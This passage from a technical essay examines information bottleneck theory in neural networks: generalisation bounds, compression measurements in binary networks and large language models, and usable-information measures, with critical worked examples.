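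A defender of the bottleneck can reply that the network discards the information after its last convolutional layer. *PIE* (2021), which proposes another invertible design, points out that i-RevNet is invertible only up to its last layer. A choice among 1,000 classes can carry at most 9.97 bits, so the final prediction must lose some of the 15.6 bits needed to identify one image among 50,000.

The reply is correct, but compression at the output can't explain why some classifiers generalise and others don't. The output of any classifier with 1,000 possible answers carries at most 9.97 bits, even if the classifier answers at random or has memorised its training set. The original theory was more interesting because it concerned the hidden layers, where networks can differ in what they keep. i-RevNet shows that compression in those layers is not necessary for generalisation, but not whether it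 helps networks that aren't built to be invertible.

### A bound on the generalisation gap

Mathematical work has tried to establish the causal claim directly. The quantity of interest is the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new data and its average loss on the n training examples. In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

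$$\sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;T)} + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The conjecture fails if the network learns T from the same training examples, as networks usually do. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed a counterexample, and a simple case shows the problem. Suppose two equally common classes are labelled 0 and 1, and the map from X to T outputs the correct label for every training image and 0 for any other image. T has at most 1 bit of complexity, even though the map has to store the entire training set. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the formula limits the error gap to about 2%. But the network makes no errors on the training images and is wrong on about half of the new ones.

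Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that accounts for this. Write φ for the learned map from X to T and S for the training set. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;T\,|\,Y) + I(\phi;S) + 1}{n}}$$

The first term, the information T keeps beyond the label, replaces the conjecture's I(X;T) and enters the bound directly instead of as a power of 2. Unlike I(X;T), it can be zero for a representation that keeps all the information about the label. The second term, I(φ;S), measures how much the learned map depends on the particular training set. In the memorising example, the map encodes the labels of all n images, so I(φ;S) is at least about n bits when the labels are random, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

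The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new data.
- The loss has an upper limit.
- The input and the learned map each have finitely many possible values, as they do on a digital computer. Kawaguchi and colleagues also give modified bounds for continuous inputs.

If φ does not depend on the training set, the second term disappears. This can happen when someone trains the early layers on a large public collection of images, freezes them, and then trains only the last few layers on separate data. In this case, the theorem gives a reason to prefer representations with little surplus information.

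When the network learns all its layers together, the bound holds for each layer, and the lowest value can be used. Its two terms tend to change in opposite directions with depth. At the input, T is X itself, so the map doesn't depend on the training set, but T keeps everything about the input. Deeper layers may keep less, but producing them takes more weights, all of which depend on the training data. The bound for the final output contains only I(φ;S), so a network can have a good guarantee without any compressed hidden layer. Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation errors, but not the only way or a necessary one.

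Reducing a layer's surplus information lowers the upper bound on the generalisation gap, but the gap itself may stay the same, so the bound does not establish that compression causes better generalisation. In the parity example, a hidden layer with a different codeword for each input has 2 surplus bits and a layer that contains only the parity has none, yet the two networks have identical outputs and therefore identical gaps. In a deterministic network that gives different activations to different inputs, the first term of the bound is H(X|Y) in every layer regardless of training, so it cannot distinguish a good network from a bad one.

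A small generalisation gap doesn't mean high accuracy. A network that outputs the same class for every image has no surplus information and almost no gap, but with ten equally common classes it is wrong 90% of the time. Kawaguchi and colleagues report that estimates of their bound's main terms strongly predicted the gap in experiments with a range of architectures. This is evidence that compression is associated with a small gap, but not necessarily with high accuracy on new data.

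### 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger (May 2026) tested whether compression occurs and whether it accompanies accuracy, using networks whose complexity is finite and, for narrow layers, can be measured by counting. They ran 125 experiments three times each, training 375 networks in total. The fully connected hidden layers had binary activations, so each neuron output 1 if its total input was positive and 0 otherwise. This step function has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so during training they treated it as a line with a slope of 1 near zero. The weights were real numbers.

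The four datasets were the 2017 task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The architectures differed in depth and width. Some had a narrow middle layer of 2 to 10 neurons, and others placed binary layers after the convolutional part of LeNet5, an early image classifier. Many experiments also varied the weight decay across ten strengths from 0.1 to 2. Nothnagel and Geiger trained each network for 3,000 epochs and measured the scores on data they had not used for training.

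They defined the compression factor as the drop from a layer's highest complexity to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest complexity. A layer that peaked at 8 bits and averaged 6 over those epochs would have a factor of 25%. A large majority of the experiments had a factor of at least 25%. Stronger weight decay tended to increase it, most clearly on the 2017 task and CIFAR-10. These figures are good evidence that real loss of information, not only clustering, is common in this kind of network.

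These results are weaker evidence for two phases. In the networks whose paths Nothnagel and Geiger examine closely, complexity was highest at the first epoch, so it did not rise before it fell. They suggest that random starting weights already produce varied binary patterns, whereas the first activations in ordinary networks are small and occupy only a few bins. Also, the compression factor is positive whenever complexity ends below its peak, even if complexity rises again late in training.

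Three examples show how much a single number can hide:

- A network on MNIST compressed strongly within the first hundred epochs and ended slightly above log₂ 10 bits, which suggests roughly one activation pattern per digit. Its accuracy was 96.8%.
- On FashionMNIST, the last hidden layer of a small network compressed for a while and then rose towards the complexity of the layer before it. If the two become equal, the last layer is a bijection of the previous one and adds nothing. Accuracy was 83.0%.
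- A LeNet5 network on CIFAR-10 compressed early, and faster than its relevance grew. Accuracy was only 53.3%.

To test the link with generalisation, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated Spearman's rank correlation between final complexity and final accuracy within each group of networks. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the values. A negative value means that the networks with more compressed layers were more accurate. These are the results for the last hidden layer on the image datasets:

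| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 20 neurons, then one of 10 | −0.76 | −0.36 | – |
| LeNet5 | −0.57 | −0.29 (not significant) | −0.64 |
| LeNet5 with varied layer widths | – | – | 0.49 |
| LeNet5 with two layers of 50 neurons | – | – | −0.26 (not significant) |
| Small: layers of 50, 10 and 10 neurons | 0.38 | 0.77 | – |
| Narrow middle layer, then one of 10 | 0.68 | 0.86 | – |
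| Narrow middle layer, then 10, 20 and 10 | 0.78 | 0.60 | – |

On the 2017 task, all four hidden layers had positive correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6, although the two widest were too wide for reliable estimates. Nothnagel and Geiger report 19 correlations, including those for the second-to-last layer of the small networks. Three were not statistically significant. In 12 of the other 16, more compressed layers went with lower accuracy, and in four they went with higher accuracy.

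When an architecture is tested on more than one dataset, the correlation has the same sign on each. The link between compression and accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on the architecture, and some of the positive correlations have an obvious cause. A middle layer with two binary neurons has only four possible patterns, so no later layer can carry more than 2 bits, and the network can predict at most four of the ten classes, which limits its accuracy to about 40%. Widening that layer raises both complexity and accuracy, which produces a positive correlation even if compression itself has no effect on accuracy.

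Weight decay complicates the results for the other groups. As it increased, complexity and accuracy both rose and then fell in the small FashionMNIST networks. In the LeNet5 networks with two layers of 50 neurons, accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose and then fell, as the networks went from overfitting to underfitting. Nothnagel and Geiger note that the choice of weight decay values can therefore make the correlation between complexity and accuracy positive or negative. In the MNIST networks with three layers of 20 neurons, stronger weight decay raised complexity and lowered accuracy, and they had no explanation for the rise in complexity.

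Their general explanation for the mixed signs is that a layer can lose complexity in two ways. It can drop irrelevant details, which may help, or it can drop information about the label, which hurts. I(X;T) falls in both cases. Considering relevance as well would distinguish these cases, but the researchers correlated accuracy with complexity alone.

The results come mostly from layers narrow enough for reliable counting, and wider layers may behave differently. The study also cannot show whether compression causes generalisation, because changing the weight decay or the width of a layer affects much more than the network's complexity.

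## Do large language models approach the bound?

Nothnagel and Geiger could count activation patterns only in layers of about ten neurons, but a layer of a large language model has thousands. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, these models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured complexity and relevance in such models with an estimator that scales to them. They concluded that pre-training brings a model close to the best possible compression of its data, and that how close it gets predicts its benchmark scores.

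### Entropy from directions

Binning every neuron separately, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did, would take 50 times the memory of the activations themselves with 50 bins, and the largest model whose training Conklin and colleagues followed has 64 layers of 5,120 neurons. Grouping the activations by a clustering algorithm would take a separate run for every layer at each of about 150 checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Their estimator, which Conklin introduced in 2025, uses a fixed set of reference directions instead. For each layer, the procedure is:

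1. Scale every activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw 100 random directions, w₁ to w₁₀₀, all equally likely.
3. For each activation vector t, take the cosine of its angle to each of these directions, and turn the cosines into 100 probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_i(t) = \frac{\exp(\cos(t,w_i)/\varepsilon)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(t,w_j)/\varepsilon)}$$

4. Average these probabilities over all the tokens in the sample.
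5. Compute the entropy of the average and divide it by log 100, its highest possible value. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Averaging over layers gives one entropy for the whole model. To calculate complexity, they repeat steps 4 and 5 on the tokens with each input label, then subtract the weighted average of these entropies from the overall entropy. They calculate relevance, which they call expressivity, the same way with output labels.

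The number ε controls how sharply an activation favours the nearest directions. In a wide layer, random directions are almost perpendicular to any activation, so the cosines are tiny. Conklin and colleagues compensate by setting ε to roughly 1/√(2d ln 100) for a layer of d neurons. With 5,120 neurons, ε is 0.0046 and a typical cosine has a magnitude of 0.014, so a typical exponent has a magnitude of about 3. This magnitude is about the same at any other width, which makes models of different widths more comparable.

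The estimate can understate the true complexity, as a small example shows. Suppose there are four directions and two equally common tokens. The first token's activations always get the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second's always get 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. The average distribution is 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which has an entropy of 1.722 bits, while each token's own distribution has an entropy of 1.357 bits. The estimated complexity is the difference, 0.365 bits, or 0.18 after division by log₂ 4. But the activations identify the token perfectly, so the true complexity is at least 1 bit.

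The estimate is lower because it describes a blurred version of the layer. Before the division in step 5, it equals the mutual information, within the sample, between the label and the identity of a single direction drawn at random with probabilities qᵢ(t). With 100 directions, that draw can carry at most 6.64 bits. The highest single-token complexity that Conklin and colleagues found in finished models was 0.15, or about 1 bit. They do not claim to recover the true entropy, and they use the same text for every model so that the estimates are at least comparable.

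### Labels of one to four tokens

Ideally, X would be all the text up to and including the current token, and Y all the text after it. But most long stretches of text occur only once, so most labels would have no group of activations to average. Conklin and colleagues instead use the last one to four tokens, including the current one, as the input label and the same number of following tokens as the output label. If each word in "the cat sat on the mat" is a token and the current one is "sat", the single-token labels are "sat" and "on", and the two-token labels are "cat sat" and "on the". T is the activation vector at "sat" in both cases.

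The output label can include tokens after the next one because later positions in a transformer use the activations at earlier positions. In "sat on the mat", training therefore adjusts the activations at "sat" to help predict "the" and "mat" as well as "on".

The main sample consists of 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from C4, a broad crawl of web pages. Conklin and colleagues found that estimates for labels of up to three tokens began to settle by about 5,000 passages. Four-token sequences were too rare for reliable estimates.

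### Paths during pre-training

OLMo2 is a family of language models whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout pre-training. In the version with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), single-token complexity and relevance first rose together, then complexity fell while relevance stayed roughly constant. Complexity began to fall as the model's prediction error on C4 started to level off, roughly as the 2017 theory predicts. The 32-billion-parameter version also went through expansion and then compression. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the two phases also appeared with 50 directions instead of 100, and with text from two other datasets.

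When the labels were three or four tokens long, relevance fell along with complexity in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because the text before and after a given point comes from nearly the same distribution, so a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other. The drop in relevance departs from the ideal path, on which a network discards only information that does not help predict the target.

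The model also ended closer to the supposed limit, where relevance equals complexity, when the labels were longer. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards representations of tokens in context. But rare sequences could produce the same result. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, each label would pick out a single activation, whether the label came from the text before or after that activation. The average conditional entropy would be the same in both cases, so complexity would equal relevance for any network, trained or untrained. Conklin and colleagues mostly rely on shorter labels and warn that four-token estimates are noisy. But some three-token sequences are rare too, and the paper's comparison of model sizes uses three-token labels.

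In that comparison, the 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase and then oscillated, moving slowly away from the limit. Conklin and colleagues say that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. Their results for two other families, SmolLM2 and Pythia, suggest that the amount of training data matters as well:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Late in pre-training |
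|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 1 billion | 4 trillion | 4,000 | Oscillates and moves away from the limit |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 6,500 | Compresses but does not approach the limit |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.3 trillion | 214 | Compresses |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.3 trillion | 43 | Still expanding |

Size alone can't explain these paths, since the smaller Pythia model compressed and the larger one did not. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a small model may have too much data to compress and that the larger Pythia model had not trained for long enough. This explanation fits all four cases, but they proposed it after seeing the paths. The families also differ in their data and training methods. Training one model design on different amounts of the same data would be a better test.

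They also divided the information in the activations by how far back in the text it reaches. Two-token information, for example, is the information about the current token plus whatever the previous token adds:

$$I(T;x_t,x_{t-1}) = I(T;x_t) + I(T;x_{t-1}\,|\,x_t)$$

By this measure, most of the information concerned the last four tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model had more information about the current token and less about its context than the larger models did. Conklin and colleagues attribute the unexplained remainder to text further back, but some of it must come from the blur in step 3. In the example with four directions, the current token completely determines the activation, yet the measure would leave 79% of the entropy unexplained.

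### Comparing finished models

Conklin and colleagues next plotted 75 models with publicly available weights. These came from several developers, and most ended up close together near the limit. For 47 of the models, from six families, they compared the scores with average performance on six benchmarks covering expert knowledge, reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, reasoning about stories, and following instructions. These are the Spearman rank correlations with average performance, using single-token labels for the first three rows:

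| Quantity | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Relevance | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Relevance divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Conklin and colleagues call the ratio of relevance to complexity *optimality*. The ratio predicts benchmark performance even though it is measured on ordinary web text, without any of the benchmark questions. Its correlation with performance across the 47 models is 0.52. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.70, but models in the same family share much of their design and data, so the real uncertainty is larger.

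Stronger language models generally predict text better, so one would expect them to have more information about the next token. The lack of a correlation for relevance suggests that the estimate misses much of what distinguishes strong models from weak ones. That could be because it uses only angles, or because it averages over all layers, including early ones that are far from the prediction.

Larger models might be both better compressed and better at the benchmarks, without one causing the other. Conklin and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure the association that remains after accounting for the number of parameters. This controls for size but not for the quantity and quality of the training data or for later training. Any of these could improve benchmark scores and change how the activations are arranged.

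The ratio correlated with performance on the knowledge, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, but not on IFEval (0.07). IFEval tests instruction following with about 500 prompts that set checkable requirements, such as a word count. Preference information correlated with IFEval scores at 0.39. Conklin and colleagues conclude that compression of web text is related to general knowledge and reasoning, while instruction following depends more on post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to give responses people prefer.

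To measure preference information, they used 10,000 samples from Tülu, a dataset in which each prompt comes with a preferred response and a rejected one, and estimated the mutual information between the activations and the preferred-or-rejected label. This measures relevance to a different target and includes no complexity term. The highest correlation in the table is therefore evidence that it matters which information a model keeps, but not that good models are close to the bound.

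The correlation may also simply reflect how well each model recognises correct answers, a skill that would help on most of the benchmarks. Conklin and colleagues point out that Tülu's preferred responses are often more correct or more relevant than the rejected ones, so a model whose activations separate the two may have this skill. Preference information was consistently higher after post-training in Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemma 3, but earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern.

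### The line and the true curve

The limit in all these results is the straight line where relevance equals complexity. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is generally looser than the true information curve. They tried to compute the curve with the iterative algorithm from 1999, using token frequencies from 300,000 sentences. It converged for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens but began to fail above that. They therefore assumed that the curve is a straight line up to the point where a representation contains all the information the input has about the target. All the models they measured were well below that point.

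The assumption is correct when the input determines the target, as with noiseless labels, but the preceding text usually doesn't determine the next token. If T depends on Y only through X, complexity exceeds relevance by I(X;T|Y), as it did for noiseless labels. The ratio can therefore reach 1 only if this term is zero, meaning that T adds no information about the preceding text once the following text is known. In the two-bit example, the curve's slope never exceeds 0.64, so no representation has a ratio above 0.64. It is unknown how far below the line the curve for natural language lies.

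Closeness to the line on a plot is also weak evidence by itself. If relevance lies between zero and complexity, a model with complexity 0.15 can be at most 0.15 below the line, on axes that run from 0 to 1. The ratio avoids this problem because it measures the gap as a proportion of complexity.

Short labels for X can also let relevance exceed complexity. This cannot happen if X is the whole of the preceding text, but it can if X is only the last token, because T may then depend on earlier tokens that also help to predict Y. For example, suppose each passage alternates between two tokens chosen independently at random, so the next token is always the same as the second-to-last. A layer that records only the second-to-last token has no information about the last token but complete information about the next one, so its ratio of relevance to complexity is infinite.

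Some models appeared above the line when Conklin and colleagues used four-token labels. They attribute this to noise from rare sequences and to all the models being close to the line, which is plausible. But with labels of any fixed length, a ratio above 1 isn't necessarily an error, so the line isn't a strict limit for these measurements.

### What the ratio favours

Even with exact values and the correct curve, the ratio would not measure a representation's distance from that curve. In the two-bit example, optimal representations have different ratios. The bit A has a ratio of 0.531. The copy of A with 10% errors carries less information about the target but has a higher ratio, 0.602. A copy with 49% errors is also optimal, and its ratio is even closer to 0.64, but it contains almost no information. The version of A that is often replaced by a blank is not optimal, yet it has the same ratio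 as A.

This happens because the information curve starts at the origin and is concave. As complexity increases along the curve, the ratio can fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise. Conklin and colleagues say that the ratio approaches 1 wherever a model is on the bound, which is true of their straight-line bound but not of a curved one.

The ratio's correlation with performance may therefore be due in large part to complexity alone. If two models have the same relevance, the one with lower complexity has the higher ratio, and lower complexity was already associated with better performance. Comparing models of nearly equal complexity would show whether relevance also helps predict performance.

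### Angles and bijections

Mutual information doesn't change when a bijection re-encodes the activations, but an estimate based on angles can. Because of step 1, doubling every activation doesn't change the estimate, which removes the scaling problem that affects fixed bins. But adding the same vector to every activation does change it. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions. If we add 10 to the second coordinate of each, they become (1, 10) and (−1, 10), which are only about 11 degrees apart. The estimate would fall, even though no information is lost, since the next layer could subtract the 10.

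Step 1 also makes two vectors identical if they differ only in length. Conklin and colleagues reply that comparing directions is standard in language processing, and cite research suggesting that length mostly encodes how common a word is.

Estimated complexity can therefore fall either because the directions of all the activations have become more alike or because the directions for each label have become more varied. The directions for a label could become more varied when a model learns to use more context. If "bank" has almost the same activations in every sentence, single-token complexity is high. If the model then learns to represent river banks and savings banks differently, single-token complexity can fall even though the activations now contain more information about the preceding text. The fall with three-token labels is better evidence of compression, because those labels include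 some of the context. But it is still a change in how the directions cluster, and the model may have enough information to distinguish all the sequences.

### Judging a model as a whole

The paper scores an entire model because the behaviour of a large system may be hard to understand from its parts. Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, contrasts this approach with most interpretability research, which tries to find the role of individual components or layers. The essay also gives a reason why compression should help a model generalise. A lossless code keeps every detail, so two similar things can have very different codes. A code that discards irrelevant details tends to place things with the same function close together, and psychology experiments have found that people are more likely to treat two things as equivalent when their representations are close.

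In an interview in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting* (Bhatia, 2026), Conklin illustrates this with a cookery lesson. Someone who learns to make an omelette in a red bowl and remembers every detail may not recognise an omelette made in a blue one. Someone who remembers only "eggs in a pan" has forgotten too much to make an omelette.

This argument is about which representations are close together. The angle-based estimator depends on closeness but mutual information does not, so the estimator's sensitivity to bijections, a weakness in a measure of information, is an advantage in a measure of geometry. The argument better supports the claim that good models arrange their activations usefully than the claim that they approach the information bottleneck bound.

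Conklin and Hosking also argue in the interview that behaviour is a poor guide to what a model has learned. A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions, and a hundred models with identical scores may still differ in quality. Measuring their internal structure could help researchers choose among them. But the main evidence that the ratio identifies good models is its correlation with benchmark scores, so doubts about benchmarks also weaken the case for the ratio. To test whether the ratio adds information beyond benchmark scores, researchers could check whether, among models with equal scores, those with higher ratios do better on new tasks.

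A single score for a whole model also hides differences between its parts. A complexity of 0.2 in every layer gives the same average as 0.3 in half the layers and 0.1 in the other half. Even models with the same scores in every layer could work differently, as the two parity networks did. The estimates also average over millions of tokens, so a mechanism that operates on only one token in a thousand would hardly affect them.

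The ratio may still be useful for prediction. Conklin and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to stop pre-training or which checkpoint to keep, but leave both uses for future work. One set of estimates takes 10 to 70 minutes on two to eight H100 processors, depending on the model's size, which they say is much less compute than a suite of benchmarks needs. Training otherwise similar models to have different ratios could also test whether compression improves performance, which a correlation among finished models cannot show.

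## Does it help to count only information a decoder can use?

Conklin and colleagues' estimator responds to how a model arranges its activations, but only as a side effect of how the estimator approximates mutual information. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined a measure that depends on this arrangement by design. It counts only the information that a decoder from a chosen family can use, rather than everything a decoder with unlimited computing power could recover, as mutual information does.

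### Prediction with and without the representation

Let V be a family of decoders, such as all logistic regressions, which take a weighted sum of the activations and turn it into a probability. A decoder f reads T and gives a probability f[T](y) to every possible label y. The best average loss in the family is

$$H_V(Y|T) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[T](Y)\big]$$

Usable information is the amount by which reading T lowers this loss:

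$$I_V(T \to Y) = H_V(Y|\varnothing) - H_V(Y|T)$$

The symbol ∅ means the decoder gets no input. If two classes are equally common, the best loss without T is 1 bit. If the best logistic regression has a loss of 0.3 bits with T, then T has 0.7 bits of usable information for logistic regressions.

Xu and colleagues require every family of decoders, V, to let its decoders ignore T, so usable information is never negative. Usable information equals mutual information when V contains every possible decoder. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information is proportional to R², the share of the variance in Y that the regression explains.

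The formula is almost the same as the lower bound on relevance from a trained classifier, but here the limits of the decoder family are part of what the researcher wants to measure, so it doesn't matter what a better decoder would find. Restricting the family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues proved that, for families of limited complexity and bounded losses, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, even when T has many dimensions. The guarantee gets weaker as the family gets more flexible.

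### An encrypted label

Suppose a layer contains two independent fair bits, the label Y and a key K. The next layer keeps K but replaces Y with Y XOR K. This step is a bijection, because applying XOR with K again recovers Y. A third layer does this and outputs Y.

| Layer | Mutual information with Y | Usable by logistic regression | Usable by a network with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
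| K and Y XOR K | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The XOR of those two bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the encrypted bit equals the label when the key is 0 and is its opposite when the key is 1. No weighted sum of the two bits favours the correct label on average, so the best logistic regression predicts each label with probability 1/2. One more step of computation makes all the information usable again, so usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the extra step makes the existing information about the label easier to use without adding any.

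A small neural network can undo this cipher, but no practical decoder can break proper encryption. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the message from the encrypted text and the public key, so both versions have the same mutual information with any label. But a language classifier can extract almost nothing until someone decrypts the text. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also argue that the information in an object depends on the observer's computing resources. They draw this conclusion from pseudorandom generators, whose output looks random to any efficient algorithm that lacks the secret starting value.

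Usable information breaks some of the ties described earlier. For the two networks that output 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 in different orders, a logistic regression can get 1 bit about the class from one and only 0.04 bits from the other. The measure can also separate the lookup table in the parity example from the layer that copies the three input bits. If the table has a separate neuron for each input, a logistic regression can read the parity from it perfectly, but it gets no information about the parity from the copied bits. Usable information could also reflect the growing separation of the classes in *i-RevNet*, which mutual information does not measure.

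### What decoders find during training

In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020), Kleinman, Achille and colleagues used the measure to test whether networks discard irrelevant information. They trained small decoder networks on each layer's activations and calculated the decoders' loss on test data.

One task came from research on decision-making in the brain. The network receives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of two targets, one on the left and one on the right. It must choose the side whose target matches the board's main colour. The target colours are random, so the correct side is independent of the main colour. The network needs the main colour to work out the side, but not afterwards. In a network with five ReLU layers, the last layer ended with 1 bit of usable information about the side and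 almost none about the main colour. When Kleinman and colleagues trained the network to report the main colour before training it to choose the side, it kept some of the colour information and generalised worse.

They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell whether a CIFAR-10 image's class number was even or odd. Although the network never saw the ten class labels, usable information about them rose early in training, then fell from around epoch 100.

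These results, which don't rely on bins, support the idea that networks acquire irrelevant information and later discard it. But a fall in usable information means only that this kind of decoder can extract less. If the network still gives every test image a different set of activations, the true mutual information with the ten classes stays at 3.32 bits.

### A bottleneck for a chosen decoder

Suppose one person trains an encoder and freezes it, and another trains a classifier from the family V on its output. In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues asked which representation would guarantee the second person the best results on new data. They redefined both of the classical requirements:

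- T is V-sufficient if no other representation has more usable information about the label.
- A V-sufficient T is also V-minimal if decoders in V can extract as little as possible about the differences between inputs with the same label.

Measuring minimality takes an extra step because these decoders predict labels and cannot output an image. Dubois and colleagues therefore use a fixed rule to give arbitrary labels to all the images of one class. For photographs of cats and dogs, a rule might label some of the cats 0 and the rest 1. The researchers then measure the usable information about these labels and average it over rules and classes. The average is zero if no decoder in V can distinguish one cat from another or one dog from another.

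They prove that if T is V-minimal and V-sufficient, every classifier in V that fits the training data as well as possible also achieves the lowest possible loss on new data. The reason is that a classifier that is right about every cat in the training set but wrong about some new cats treats the two groups differently. An adjusted version could therefore predict better than chance whether a cat was in the training set. Membership of the training set is one of the arbitrary labellings, so T was not V-minimal.

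The proof makes several assumptions:

- The input determines the label.
- The training set contains at least one example of every class.
- Inputs, labels and representations have finitely many possible values, with at least as many values of T as there are labels.
- The classifier minimises the logarithmic loss used above.
- The family can make constant and fully confident predictions, treats all labels alike, and contains the adjusted classifiers that the proof needs. Dubois and colleagues say that neural networks, logistic regressions and decision trees qualify.

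I think the theorem's larger limitation is that it moves the difficulty from the classifier to the encoder. An ideal encoder must sort every possible image into the right class, including images nobody has labelled. On the training set, the memorising map from the earlier counterexample would look both sufficient and minimal. Dubois and colleagues also bound the error from estimating their objective with limited data, but one part of the bound is as large as the minimality term can ever be and does not shrink with more data. The bound therefore guarantees little about that term.

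In practice, they minimise

$$-I_V(T \to Y) + \beta\, I_V(T \to \text{arbitrary labels within a class})$$

Here β multiplies the minimality term. The encoder feeds several classifiers with the same architecture. One is trained to predict the true labels, and typically three or four others are trained to predict arbitrary ones. Training adjusts the encoder to help the first classifier and hinder the others.

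To test the theorem, Dubois and colleagues looked for the worst classifier that still fitted the training data. These are the losses on new images for several ways of training the encoder:

| Training of the encoder | Worst classifier | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard against overfitting | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Weight decay | 10.25 | 4.96 |
| Dropout (switching off random neurons) | 1.90 | 1.49 |
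| Penalty on a bound for I(X;T) | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| New objective, with a larger decoder family | 1.94 | 1.74 |
| New objective, with a smaller decoder family | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| New objective, with the classifier's own family | 1.41 | 1.38 |

The new objective worked best when it used the same family as the later classifier. But the test favored it, because Dubois and colleagues had deliberately left out other features of training that reduce overfitting. In ordinary training, it did slightly worse than dropout.

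They also overlaid handwritten digits on CIFAR-10 photographs as a distraction. As β rose, classifiers predicted the digit from T less accurately. On the original photographs, raising β always narrowed the gap between training and test performance, but above a β of about 10 the representation lost much of its information about the label.

Finally, Dubois and colleagues trained 562 convolutional networks with different settings and measured how far a hidden layer was from minimal, using decoders with the same architecture as the layers that followed it. Kendall's rank correlation between this measure and the generalisation gap in accuracy was 0.47, so about 74% of pairs of networks were in the same order on both. The best of four earlier measures reached 0.39 on these networks, although it had reached 0.48 in the study they used for comparison. This is better evidence for a link with generalisation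 than the mixed signs in the binary networks, but the correlation does not show that being closer to minimal causes a smaller gap.

### How much of its input a layer preserves

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, applied a similar idea to the information each layer keeps. They studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0. They also trained two designs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for a total of 13 networks.

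A convolutional layer applies the same filters to many small patches of its input. Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output at that position. They measured the decoder's R² on patches from 8,000 other images. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average patch.

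In seven of the nine ImageNet networks, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. It ended at 0.66 in MobileNetV2 and 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0.

How much variation a layer has to fit into its output predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues counted how many independent directions account for 98% of the variance in the patches and divided that number by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet50 have the same dimensions, but their ratios are 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6. Their recoverability is 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, so the layer with the lowest ratio preserves the most.

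To isolate the effect of training, they gave each layer random weights but kept its input patches the same. The trained weights made the input less recoverable than the random weights did, on average, in 10 of the 13 networks, but the average differences were small, from −0.10 to +0.04. The fall in recoverability with depth is weak evidence that the layers have learned to discard irrelevant details, because random filters of the same shape discard nearly as much.

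Some of the small averages combine opposing effects. Spiridonov and colleagues copied single properties of the trained weights into random layers. Copying the directions the filters respond to raised recoverability in 11 networks, while copying how strongly the filters respond to different directions lowered it in all 13. In ResNet50, the overall effect of training was close to zero.

Recoverability differs from complexity in three ways. It is relative to each layer's own input, so a late layer can score close to 1 even if earlier layers have lost most of the image. It depends on the decoder, and in layers that compress their input, larger decoders recovered more. It also gives more weight to directions in which the input varies more. Suppose an input has two independent Gaussian coordinates with variances of 100 and 1. One layer passes on only the first coordinate and another passes on only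 the second, each with noise equal to 1% of the signal's variance. Both layers carry 3.33 bits of information about the input, but recoverability is 0.98 for the first layer and 0.01 for the second.

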